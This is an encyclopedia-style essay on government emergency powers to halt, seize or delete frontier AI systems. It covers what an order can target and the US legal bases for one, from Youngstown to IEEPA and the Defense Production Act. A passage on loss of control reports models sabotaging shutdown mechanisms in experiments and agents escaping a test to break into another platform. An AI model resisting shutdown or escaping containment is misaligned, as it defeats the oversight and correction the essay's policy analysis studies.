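# Emergency powers of the state to restrict hazardous AI development and deployment

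## What an emergency restriction is and what it would act on

Governments have long had powers to isolate people who endanger others and to stop, seize or destroy dangerous private property. Health officers quarantine travellers, aviation regulators ground aircraft, and fire brigades pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. An emergency restriction on artificial intelligence would be a similar order, applied to an AI system or to something the system needs to run. The obvious targets are frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A handful of mostly American companies build them, and OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. Such restrictions became a practical question in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

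An emergency power is legal authority to act faster or more severely than ordinary procedure allows in response to an urgent danger. Much of the speed comes from letting an agency's order take effect before a court reviews it. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) finds such powers in almost every regulated field. How far an agency can act without a court varies widely. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a district court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order, for up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable.

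The emergency restriction most often proposed for AI is a shutdown order, a binding government order to limit, suspend or switch off a system. Journalists and legislators tend to call it a "kill switch". Perez objects to that phrase because it suggests a device, when much of the difficulty is deciding who may use the power and on what evidence.

Emergency powers get confused with ordinary regulation, licensing and liability, and California produced examples of most of these within one week of November 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom published an expert panel's recommendations, which according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) include an emergency power for state officials to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI system when its developer refuses to contain it. The panel also wants independent auditors to test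 models and the state to set safety standards. These measures are ordinary regulation, which binds developers at all times and doesn't require the state to find an emergency. Licensing makes an activity unlawful until the state permits it, and the panel would license only the auditors. In the same week, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its AI agents. The lawsuit concerns liability, which is legal responsibility for harm already done. The prospect of paying damages may make a company careful, but an award of damages doesn't shut down an AI system.

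A company decides for itself when to start and end a voluntary pause, and it can act quickly. When OpenAI's monitoring flags an agent's behaviour as dangerous, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports. Few governments could act that fast. Campaigners reply that nobody outside the company can enforce its promise to pause. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, complains that under the early voluntary policies each company decided for itself what counted as an emergency, and could set its policy aside if a rival looked more dangerous. A state power therefore matters mostly when the company cannot or will not act.

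Few governments have an emergency power suited to AI. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. No American instrument written for AI gave anyone authority to halt a running system. California's plan does not change that yet, because its recommendations need legislation (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

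### What an order could reach

A model is made in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Researchers call the chips and the data centres that house them "compute". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, even if they didn't train it.

An order could aim at any of these things, and different people control each.

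| Target | Who controls it | What an order could do | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The developer, sometimes on a cloud company's machines | Halt the run | Earlier models and saved copies of the unfinished one |
| Stored weights | The developer, and anyone who has copied or stolen them | Seal them, hand them over or delete them | Copies nobody has declared |
| Model served from the developer's computers | The developer and its cloud host | Cut off some or all users | Instructions the model has already issued |
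| Customer's private deployment | The customer and the data centre it rents from | Make the customer or the host shut it down | Access the system has gained elsewhere |
| Published weights | Everyone who has downloaded them | Take down the download page, forbid use | Every copy already downloaded |
| Chips | Their owners; chip makers control new supply | Restrict sales, seize or disable chips | Chips whose location officials do not know |
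| Data centres | The operator; a utility supplies the power | Cut the network connection or the power | On-site backup power, other sites |
| Staff | The employer, and the staff themselves | Bar them from certain work or access | What they already know |

Control over a model is concentrated during training and spreads once its weights are published. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 chips, in a facility that is hard to hide, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The state can therefore direct an order against a training run to one developer and inspect one large building, but an order against published weights would have to reach an unknown number of holders, many of them abroad.

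Private deployments are the difficult middle case. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's closed weights, adapts them for commercial hacking work and runs the result in rented data-centre space. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the adapted system or the hardware, so serving an order on the developer would achieve nothing. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the California report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

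Agents complicate a restriction further. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it send messages, run code or spend money. Perez distinguishes the model, which only emits a request to send an email, from the conventional program that holds the account and sends it. Someone can therefore halt the agent by revoking a password or closing an account, whatever the model outputs. But the program may sit on one company's server and the model on another's, and stopping either leaves the other running. According to Axios, no single shutoff would stop a strong system spread over many machines. Halting an agent also doesn't reverse payments it has already made.

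Perez also offers some evidence on whether law or engineering is the main obstacle to stopping a harmful system. He had two language models code about 1,200 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing element was mostly legal authority for deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly technical means for physical harms and agents. Machine coding of news-based records is imprecise, but if the pattern holds, a new statute alone would help least with agents and systems that cause physical harm, which are the ones people worry about most.

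Orders that target chips and people have the broadest reach. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures that range from inspecting data centres to tracking key researchers and banning whole lines of research. Most of these would be part of a planned halt, perhaps an international one, and would take far longer to set up than an emergency allows. An emergency order can still cover staff, as one in June 2026 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

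### Four kinds of order

Whatever the target, officials can order roughly four things. They can stop an activity, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did in March 2019 when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. They can isolate something suspect until there is reason to think it safe, as a health officer does when confining a traveller exposed to measles until the incubation period ends. They can take something over and use it, as a city does when it commandeers a hotel for flood evacuees. Or they can destroy it, as agriculture departments do with poultry flocks that carry bird flu.

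Each has a fairly natural equivalent for AI. Stopping means halting a training run or withdrawing a model from its users. Isolation would keep the weights intact, and perhaps the model running, on machines with no outside connection while inspectors test it. A takeover would put officials in charge of the weights or the data centre, though they would probably need the company's engineers to use either.

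Destruction means deleting the weights, and there is a partial precedent for this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete the models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. The Commission was enforcing consumer protection law, not responding to an emergency. As Perez points out, it had to rely on the firm's sworn statement that the models were gone, because an outsider cannot readily confirm that nobody kept a copy.

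### Why act before a full hearing

People who want such powers usually cite two dangers. One is misuse, such as using a capable model to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through two versions of this, one in which a foreign actor steals a model's weights and one in which users get around a public model's safeguards. The other danger is loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Colgan and colleagues observe that in cases of misuse there is an owner whom officials can order to act. If a system has escaped its operator's control, there may be nobody who can comply with an order.

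The evidence for loss of control is mixed. Perez reports one set of experiments, with over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a separate benchmark built from realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. He concludes that the behaviour is possible, but that nobody has shown it to be common. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident made loss of control a concern outside the laboratory, but it does not establish how often it happens.

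Two features of these dangers are supposed to justify acting first and holding the hearing later. The simpler one is speed. Courts and agencies mostly act after harm has become visible, and an AI agent can do a great deal in the time it takes to schedule a hearing. But speed supports an emergency power only for dangers that unfold over hours, days or weeks. If the harm takes minutes, a government order will also come too late, and only an automatic brake or the company's own staff could help.

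Irreversibility is the more important claim. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could recover it, and rates both the development and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. The reason is that a trained model can be copied. Before training finishes, officials need to watch a few very large sites. Afterwards they need to watch every cluster able to run the model, and even a state that honestly deletes its copies may be unable to prove it to a rival. By contrast, officials can lift a pause at any time. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". An emergency order can help only where control can still be regained.

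Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for halting frontier development, and his category of catastrophically dangerous models is wide enough to include models that someone could modify into dangerous ones. Pauses are also harder to reverse than they look. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply and two drillers later went bankrupt. Restricting a model by mistake can therefore do permanent harm, as can waiting by mistake. The case for acting before a hearing requires that mistaken waiting would do much more harm, which depends on how dangerous the model is, the question the hearing would have examined.

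The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) raises the opposing worry, that fear of AI could make emergency powers normal before any emergency has happened. Many state emergency statutes were written with floods and enemy attacks in mind but cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares an emergency under one of them may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan and Pennsylvania limited these powers after their governors had used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

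The Cato Institute would limit emergency powers over AI rather than reject them. It would require a declaration to rest on objective, independently checked findings and to lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short window, such as 14 days. It would also rule out commandeering. The California panel's plan partly meets these conditions. It would require officials to have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, choose the least restrictive measure that works, and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed.

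The biggest problem is probably getting independent evidence of a danger. The Cato Institute thinks a laboratory's internal warning should not be enough on its own, but under almost every AI instrument Perez examined, officials would rely on the regulated firm for what they know about a danger. A body can make an independent finding within hours only if it has access before anything goes wrong.

### Five questions

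Most of the disagreement about emergency powers, old or new, comes down to five questions:

1. What finding of fact must come before anyone may use the power? (Lawyers call this the trigger.)
2. Who decides, and who can overrule them?
3. What may they order, and against which part of the system?
4. How long does the order last, and what ends it?
5. Who bears the cost, including the cost of an order that turns out to be mistaken?

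The 737 MAX grounding illustrates a full set of answers. After two crashes in five months, the Federal Aviation Administration acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. It used its own statutory authority and did not go to court first. It barred US airlines from flying the aircraft and everyone else from flying it in US airspace, but let planes already in the air continue to their next landing. The order had no end date. The agency lifted it after twenty months, in November 2020, once it had specified the repairs that every aircraft needed before flying again; Perez finds nothing comparable in AI governance. Boeing and the airlines bore billions of dollars in losses.

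## Where the legal authority comes from

The Federal Aviation Administration could ground the 737 MAX without going to court because Congress had already given it power to issue emergency orders. An official who wants to stop an AI system also needs legal authority, since a company can ask a court to set aside an order issued without it. In the United States, that authority can come from three sources. A legislature may have passed a statute that grants the power, as Congress did for aviation. A president or governor may declare an emergency, which activates powers that a legislature granted in advance. Or a president may claim inherent executive power, meaning authority that comes from the Constitution and needs no statute.

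The safest source of authority is a statute that names the power, but Perez found none among the American instruments written for AI. Officials therefore rely on laws that Congress passed for other purposes. The June 2026 order against Anthropic most likely rested on export-control law, according to the legal publication Lawfare, though the government did not publish its legal basis at the time.

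### A president with no statute

The leading case on inherent power, *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, arose in April 1952, during the Korean War. The United Steelworkers had announced a strike, and President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take control of the country's steel mills. Truman could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to send the strikers back to work for eighty days (Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*), but Congress had passed that law over his veto and many people saw it as hostile to labour. In court, his lawyers relied only on inherent power, not on any statute, and told the trial judge that courts could not control a president's use of that power in an emergency (Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*).

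The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, took the strictest view. He held that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized this one. Some of the justices who voted with him were less strict. Harold Burton reserved judgement on a president who faces an imminent invasion or attack, as vLex's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* recounts, and Tom Clark accepted that a president has extensive authority in a grave national emergency.

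Lawyers now rely mostly on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* sets out his three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the act. The president's power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result depends heavily on circumstances.
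3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then at its lowest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had already laid down other procedures for taking over private property.

If a president ordered a developer to halt a training run and cited no statute, the order would fall outside the first category. Government lawyers would argue for the second, since Congress has said nothing about halting training runs. The developer would argue for the third, and could point out that Congress has granted powers to stop aircraft, factories and pollution, always with conditions, but has chosen not to grant one for AI. The second category seems the better fit, because the statutes that counted against Truman dealt with seizing property, which he had done, and no federal statute deals so directly with training runs.

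Congress could change that. If it voted down a shutdown bill, a later shutdown order would look like defiance. If it passed one with conditions, an order that ignored them would fall into the third category. A pending bill has neither effect. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is one example, according to *AI models are escaping their cages* from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

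Even in the second category, the order would fail on Black's reasoning, because telling a company what it may do with its own computers requires legislation. The president's strongest argument would rest on the exceptions that Burton and Clark left open. Those exceptions fit a model that is already attacking a power grid much better than a training run that might produce a dangerous model next year.

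The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that a president could go further and use war powers to take "just enough control" of AI companies to impose a pause. But the Supreme Court ruled against Truman even though he wanted the steel for a war already under way. The executive branch still claims some inherent power. Lawfare quotes a recent opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which claims that "pockets" of such authority exist in domestic affairs.

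An unlawful order can also work for a while. The Supreme Court moved fast in the steel case and still took about eight weeks from Truman's order to decide it. Anthropic withdrew its two models within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's instruction. A developer that obeys first and sues afterwards may win only after the pause has had most of its effect.

### Declared emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares a national emergency but confers no power over companies. The president must publish the declaration, specify the emergency statutes to be used, and keep records of the rules made under them. The declaration lapses after a year unless renewed. The Act does not define "national emergency".

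Congress can end an emergency early only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. Renewal is easier. Dozens of declarations remain in force, and the oldest made under the main economic statute dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, more than four decades ago.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the economic statute that presidents have used in the great majority of declared emergencies. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Once the president has declared an emergency over that threat, he may investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has some interest.

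An AI order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would have to address a foreign threat and apply to property in which a foreign party has an interest. Foreign spies stealing model weights would probably count as a foreign threat, but an American model that escaped its American developer's control would be much harder to describe that way. A foreign customer's account clearly involves a foreign interest. To halt a training run in Virginia, however, government lawyers might have to point to foreign investors in the developer, which would be an aggressive way to justify a shutdown. IEEPA therefore suits an order cutting off foreign users far better than an order halting domestic development.

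The Act also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", such as books and films. Nobody knows whether model weights qualify, and *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, leaves the question open. Weights are sent as a file, like an electronic book, but a person cannot read them, as the survey points out in its discussion of free speech. If a court treated weights as informational material, a president could not use IEEPA to stop a company from sending them abroad.

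In 2023 President Joe Biden used IEEPA to have the Commerce Department draft rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful AI models. He relied on an emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, rather than declaring a new one over AI. A president who wants to act on AI may therefore be able to use an emergency already in force.

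An older law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, lets a president who has proclaimed a war or national emergency close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. It does not require a foreign threat. Bullock and colleagues think the definition could technically cover many modern computers, although data centres that communicate by optical fibre might fall outside it. The power grew out of early radio law, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes it as little used and largely forgotten. To uphold its use against AI data centres, a court would have to accept that Congress had authorised their closure in a provision about radio beacons.

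### The tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court decided its most important IEEPA case so far. President Donald Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Small businesses and twelve states sued and won. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion in tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

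The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government's case depended on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. None of the nine verbs in the relevant clause refers to raising revenue. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the half century since Congress passed it.

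The ruling leaves room for a possible AI order. The Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, and it contrasted tariffs with the Act's ordinary uses, such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions. Barring foreigners from using a model looks like one of those ordinary uses, so a president could ban foreign subscriptions to a model with less legal risk than putting a levy on them.

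The major questions doctrine is the harder part of the case. Under this rule of interpretation, courts want clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that an agency or president has a power of vast economic or political significance. Courts have used it mostly against ambitious readings of old statutes. In recent years the Supreme Court has rejected a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers, which the government had based on a workplace safety law, and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, which it had based on a law about emergencies. The Court could have read either law broadly enough to cover the government's action, but refused to do so.

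Roberts applied the doctrine to the tariffs and rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt. He quoted Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary. The three dissenters would not have applied it to a foreign-affairs statute like this one.

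Commentators disagree about how much of the major questions doctrine survives the Supreme Court's tariff ruling. The Regulatory Review considers the doctrine "more tenuous" now. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) observes that four separate opinions endorsed it, each in a different way. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Court has never settled what counts as vast significance.

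For AI restrictions, how the justices would vote probably matters more than the legal theory. Three justices would require clear statutory language even in an emergency. Three others have tended to read broad emergency language generously, as they did in dissent when the Court rejected the cancellation of student debt. The last three are inclined to give a president latitude in foreign affairs, and Roberts left open how the clear-language requirement applies to foreign-affairs powers other than tariffs. An order keeping a dangerous model from foreign users might therefore win a majority even though the tariffs did not. A purely domestic order would have a worse chance, since IEEPA's text hardly covers it.

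The scale of a restriction also matters, because stopping one company's training run for a month claims less power than requiring every developer to obtain a licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that because of the doctrine and other rules of administrative law, Congress will have to legislate before agencies can run an approval system for AI models. They suggest that emergency law might still allow restrictions in a true emergency. That seems right, but even for a one-off order, the government would have to explain why no president had read the statute that way before, and the lack of precedent counted against the tariffs.

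### What the existing statutes offered in 2024, and since

Bullock and colleagues' survey remains the fullest account of what the federal government could do about AI without new legislation. They asked whether existing law would support a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models, and their short answer was "no". They then reviewed every authority that might supply part of such a system, including unlikely ones, and estimated how likely officials were to use each. They did not estimate whether each would survive in court, since that would depend on the details of the order.

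| Authority | Likelihood of use, as judged in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (directing industry for national defence) | Already in use for reporting; further use reasonably likely | President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025 |
| Export controls | Already in use for chips; further use likely | Commerce barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
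| IEEPA | Already in use; further use possible | The Supreme Court ruled out tariffs but left the blocking powers alone |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Unlikely | No known use against AI |

The survey also looked at two less direct routes. The government could write safety conditions into its contracts with AI companies. Courts have usually been lenient about such conditions, but a company could escape them by giving up the contracts. The Federal Trade Commission could treat reckless development as an unfair business practice. It has had models deleted before, as with Everalbum, but its experience is in protecting consumers, not preventing weapons development.

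The survey's most accurate prediction was that Commerce would keep using export controls. It described the individual letters that let the department impose a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. The survey mainly discussed chips, but it noted that the same rules might apply to models. Two years later, Commerce applied export controls to models that were already in public use.

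The conclusion that existing law does not authorize licensing has also held up. Lawfare examined whether the administration could use existing statutes to make companies submit models for government review. It quickly dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act because courts would probably not accept such stretched readings, and it thought the Defense Production Act was an unlikely basis for a stable system. The administration has so far avoided the question. An executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for frontier developers, which the Center for American Progress reports is unpublished.

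The federal government still lacks clear authority for a lasting system, but it has found a way to issue a sudden order. On 3 August 2026, five senators wrote to the administration asking what standards would justify restricting a model and which legal authorities it meant to use, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the complaint as being that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it.

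### Governors

States have a general police power to protect health and safety, so a state legislature can authorise the governor to act against a domestic danger without having to find that a foreign threat exists. Many legislatures have granted emergency powers broad enough to cover an AI incident. Declaring an emergency can let the governor suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer property.

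These tools would do different things to an AI company. Suspending a statute removes a legal obstacle. It might let a state hire outside engineers without competitive bidding, for example, but it does not by itself forbid a company to run a model. The power to restrict movement was meant for people and vehicles, and a court might well refuse to apply it to data. Commandeering is the most useful of the three, since a governor who controlled a data centre could turn off its machines. But that power stops at the state border, so if the developer also serves the model from another state, users there might see no interruption.

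Courts can also strike down the emergency statute itself, as Michigan's Supreme Court did in 2020 when it ruled that the state's 1945 law on open-ended emergencies gave the governor power belonging to the legislature. Pennsylvania's voters imposed their 21-day cap by amending the state constitution in 2021. Kentucky, Ohio and other states also passed limits.

The Cato Institute draws its argument about AI from this history. In its view, limits that arrive only after governors have used the powers are reactive and needlessly partisan, and it fears a repeat. Its article, published in October 2026, followed a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area at which laboratory employees speculated about swarms of AI agents taking hospital systems offline. It also cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought this significantly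 or moderately likely. A frightened public may not object much to a governor who claims too much power. The Cato Institute concludes that legislatures should settle the rules now, and proposes four:

- **An objective trigger.** Before declaring an AI emergency, a governor should need verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The law might tie these to a specific kind of incident, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid. Public anxiety would not be enough.
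- **Ratification.** The declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short window, such as 14 days.
- **A fixed term.** Even a ratified declaration should expire, and each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence.
- **A list of permitted tools.** Legislatures should say which emergency powers apply to AI, and should exclude commandeering and the suspension of unrelated statutes.

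The Cato Institute answers the objection that emergencies demand speed by saying that a governor could still act in the first hours, and that its rules only stop a temporary emergency from becoming permanent. This is convincing for the second and third proposals, but less so for the first. If the trigger is a disrupted power grid, the governor has to wait for the damage that the emergency power was supposed to prevent. The proposal also relies on an independent body that already has access to the company's systems, which no rule about governors would provide.

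People who favour broad standby powers would disagree most with the fourth proposal. They argue that legislators cannot list the right tools for a danger they have not seen. A statute drafted a few years ago might have covered training runs and published weights but missed agents that break out of a test and attack another company. The federal government argued similarly in the student debt case, saying that the whole point of an emergency statute was to leave discretion for the unforeseen. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. But Judge Richard Taranto, dissenting when a lower court heard the tariff case, saw nothing improper in such discretion. He called IEEPA an "eyes-open congressional grant of broad emergency authority", according to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*, and thought Congress had protected itself with demanding procedures.

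There is also a practical argument for a broad power, which at least comes with its own procedures. An official who believes a catastrophe is near will probably act with or without a suitable law. If only narrow powers are available, the official will stretch an unrelated statute, and the company will not know in advance what evidence the government needs or how the order ends.

Taranto's defence depends on those procedures working, and the federal record is not encouraging. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can renew a declaration every year by publishing a notice, and Congress has to override his veto to stop him. Under the Cato Institute's second proposal, the declaration expires unless the governor wins a vote to extend it. A legislature worried about unforeseen dangers could therefore give the governor wide discretion over what to order, instead of the fixed list of tools,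 and still make the declaration expire after 14 days. The main exception would be an order to delete a model's weights, because the deletion would outlast the declaration.

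## Compulsory acquisition of AI companies, computers and models

The state could take a model's weights instead of ordering the company to delete them. This would be compulsory acquisition, in which the state takes ownership or control of private property without the owner's consent, normally for payment. American lawyers call the power "eminent domain" and each use of it a "condemnation". Governments mainly use the power to get land for roads, dams and pipelines.

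People who want to nationalise AI often do not specify which of several arrangements they mean. The choice determines who ends up with the model.

| Arrangement | What the state gets | Example | Who controls the property afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent purchase | Ownership | Land for a dam | The state and its contractors |
| Temporary requisition | Possession for a period | US coal mines in 1943 | The state, then the owner again |
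| Compelled priority contract | Goods or services ahead of other customers | Ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic | The owner |
| Forced sale | Nothing, because a private buyer takes over | The dating app Grindr in 2020 | The buyer |

A forced sale helps only if the problem is who the owner is, because a dangerous model stays dangerous under a new owner. US officials made the Chinese company Kunlun sell Grindr, for example, because they worried about who could read its users' data, and the app kept running as before.

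### How a US condemnation works

A federal agency that wants to condemn property goes through four steps:

1. **Authority.** Congress must have authorised the acquisition and provided the money. An 1888 law lets any federal officer with authority to buy land condemn it as well. Congress has passed no equally general law for software or whole companies.
2. **Public use.** The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property only for "public use". Courts read the phrase generously. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment scheme. Protecting the public from a dangerous model would almost certainly qualify.
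3. **Possession.** The agency sues in a federal court, and ordinarily it gets the property only after the court has set a price. For land there is a faster route. Under a 1931 law, the agency files a declaration and deposits its own estimate of the value, and ownership passes at once.
4. **Valuation.** A jury, or a commission that the judge appoints, decides the market value. This can take years, but under the 1931 law the agency already owns the land by then.

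With authority and money from Congress, an agency could therefore take ownership of a data centre in a day. The fast route would not cover the model weights stored there, because they are not land. The building may also belong to a cloud company that has done nothing wrong and uses it to serve many other customers. The amount the government would owe for a model it considered dangerous is a separate dispute.

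### Wartime seizures

In wartime the US government has usually taken possession of businesses only temporarily. It ran the railways from the end of 1917 until March 1920. During the Second World War it seized dozens of plants and mines, mostly to end labour disputes that threatened production.

*United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) arose from one of these seizures. President Franklin Roosevelt had the Secretary of the Interior take possession of the mines on 1 May 1943 to prevent a national coal strike. The government held the Pewee company's mine until 12 October. The managers stayed but had to agree to act as the government's agents. Each mine flew the American flag and displayed signs reading "United States Property!"

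Pewee sued over the losses it had made in those months. The government argued that the seizure was a formality and that it had not really taken the business. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four and upheld an award of a little over $2,200, the part of the loss caused by wage rises the government had ordered. Justice Black, writing for four of the five, reasoned that whoever operates a business gets its profits and must also bear its losses. Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote on the narrower ground that the government owed only for losses its own decisions had caused. The dispute was about payment, not the president's authority to seize the mines, the issue on which Truman lost a year later.

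If officials took formal charge of an AI developer and gave its managers instructions, a court that followed *Pewee Coal* would probably find that the government had taken the business, even if the same people still ran it. The government could not avoid paying compensation by calling the takeover supervision.

Otherwise, the coal mine seizures are a poor guide to seizing AI. Roosevelt wanted more coal, and the mines' managers already knew how to produce it. Nearly all the wartime seizures were meant to secure production. So is a surviving power from the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take over a factory whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. The mines were also easy to return, because they were in working order and the coal companies could carry on running them. Returning a dangerous model to its developer would bring back the original danger,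 unless someone had made the model safer first.

### The atomic monopoly

The most complete American precedent for taking over a technology is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and of every plant that could make such material in quantity. Private citizens could not possess fissile material, and anyone who had some had to surrender it for compensation. Miners could still dig uranium ore but needed a licence to sell it. The Act also abolished, with compensation, patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and it treated information about both as secret from the moment of its creation.

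The monopoly was strict, but in 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel.

Three features made the takeover easier than it would be for AI. The government had already built almost the whole industry during the war, so it had few private owners to displace. Fissile material is also a scarce physical substance that inspectors can weigh. Finally, the Act transferred ownership to the government and also banned private possession. Such a ban would matter even more for model weights, because without it the government could acquire a copy while the developer kept running its own.

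The Act did much worse at controlling knowledge. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had given bomb designs to Moscow before Congress passed it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Government ownership also did not keep the number of bombs down. The United States had nine nuclear weapons in 1946 and more than 18,000 by 1960. The monopoly achieved its purpose of keeping them out of private hands, but anyone proposing an AI monopoly to slow development should take account of this growth.

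### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the statute people most often suggest for directing AI companies. Title II, one of the original seven, allowed the government to requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the titles on prices and wages, labour disputes and consumer credit. The surviving Act therefore contains no general power to seize an AI laboratory or its model weights.

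Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the Act's main power of compulsion. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides this power into two parts. The president can move government orders to the front of the queue, which agencies do regularly, including for software. He can also make a company accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and has hardly used it since.

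Title III lets the government support industries that matter to defence through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Officials might use it to pay for a more secure data centre, but it does not let them close one.

Title VII contains definitions and several miscellaneous powers. It lets the government demand information from industry, and lets competing companies make voluntary agreements at the government's invitation. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the Trump administration turned to such agreements in June 2026 to address munitions shortages. These agreements could be useful for an AI pause because the Act gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but any developer could refuse to join. Title VII also contains the foreign investment law behind the Grindr sale, although a separate committee administers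 it.

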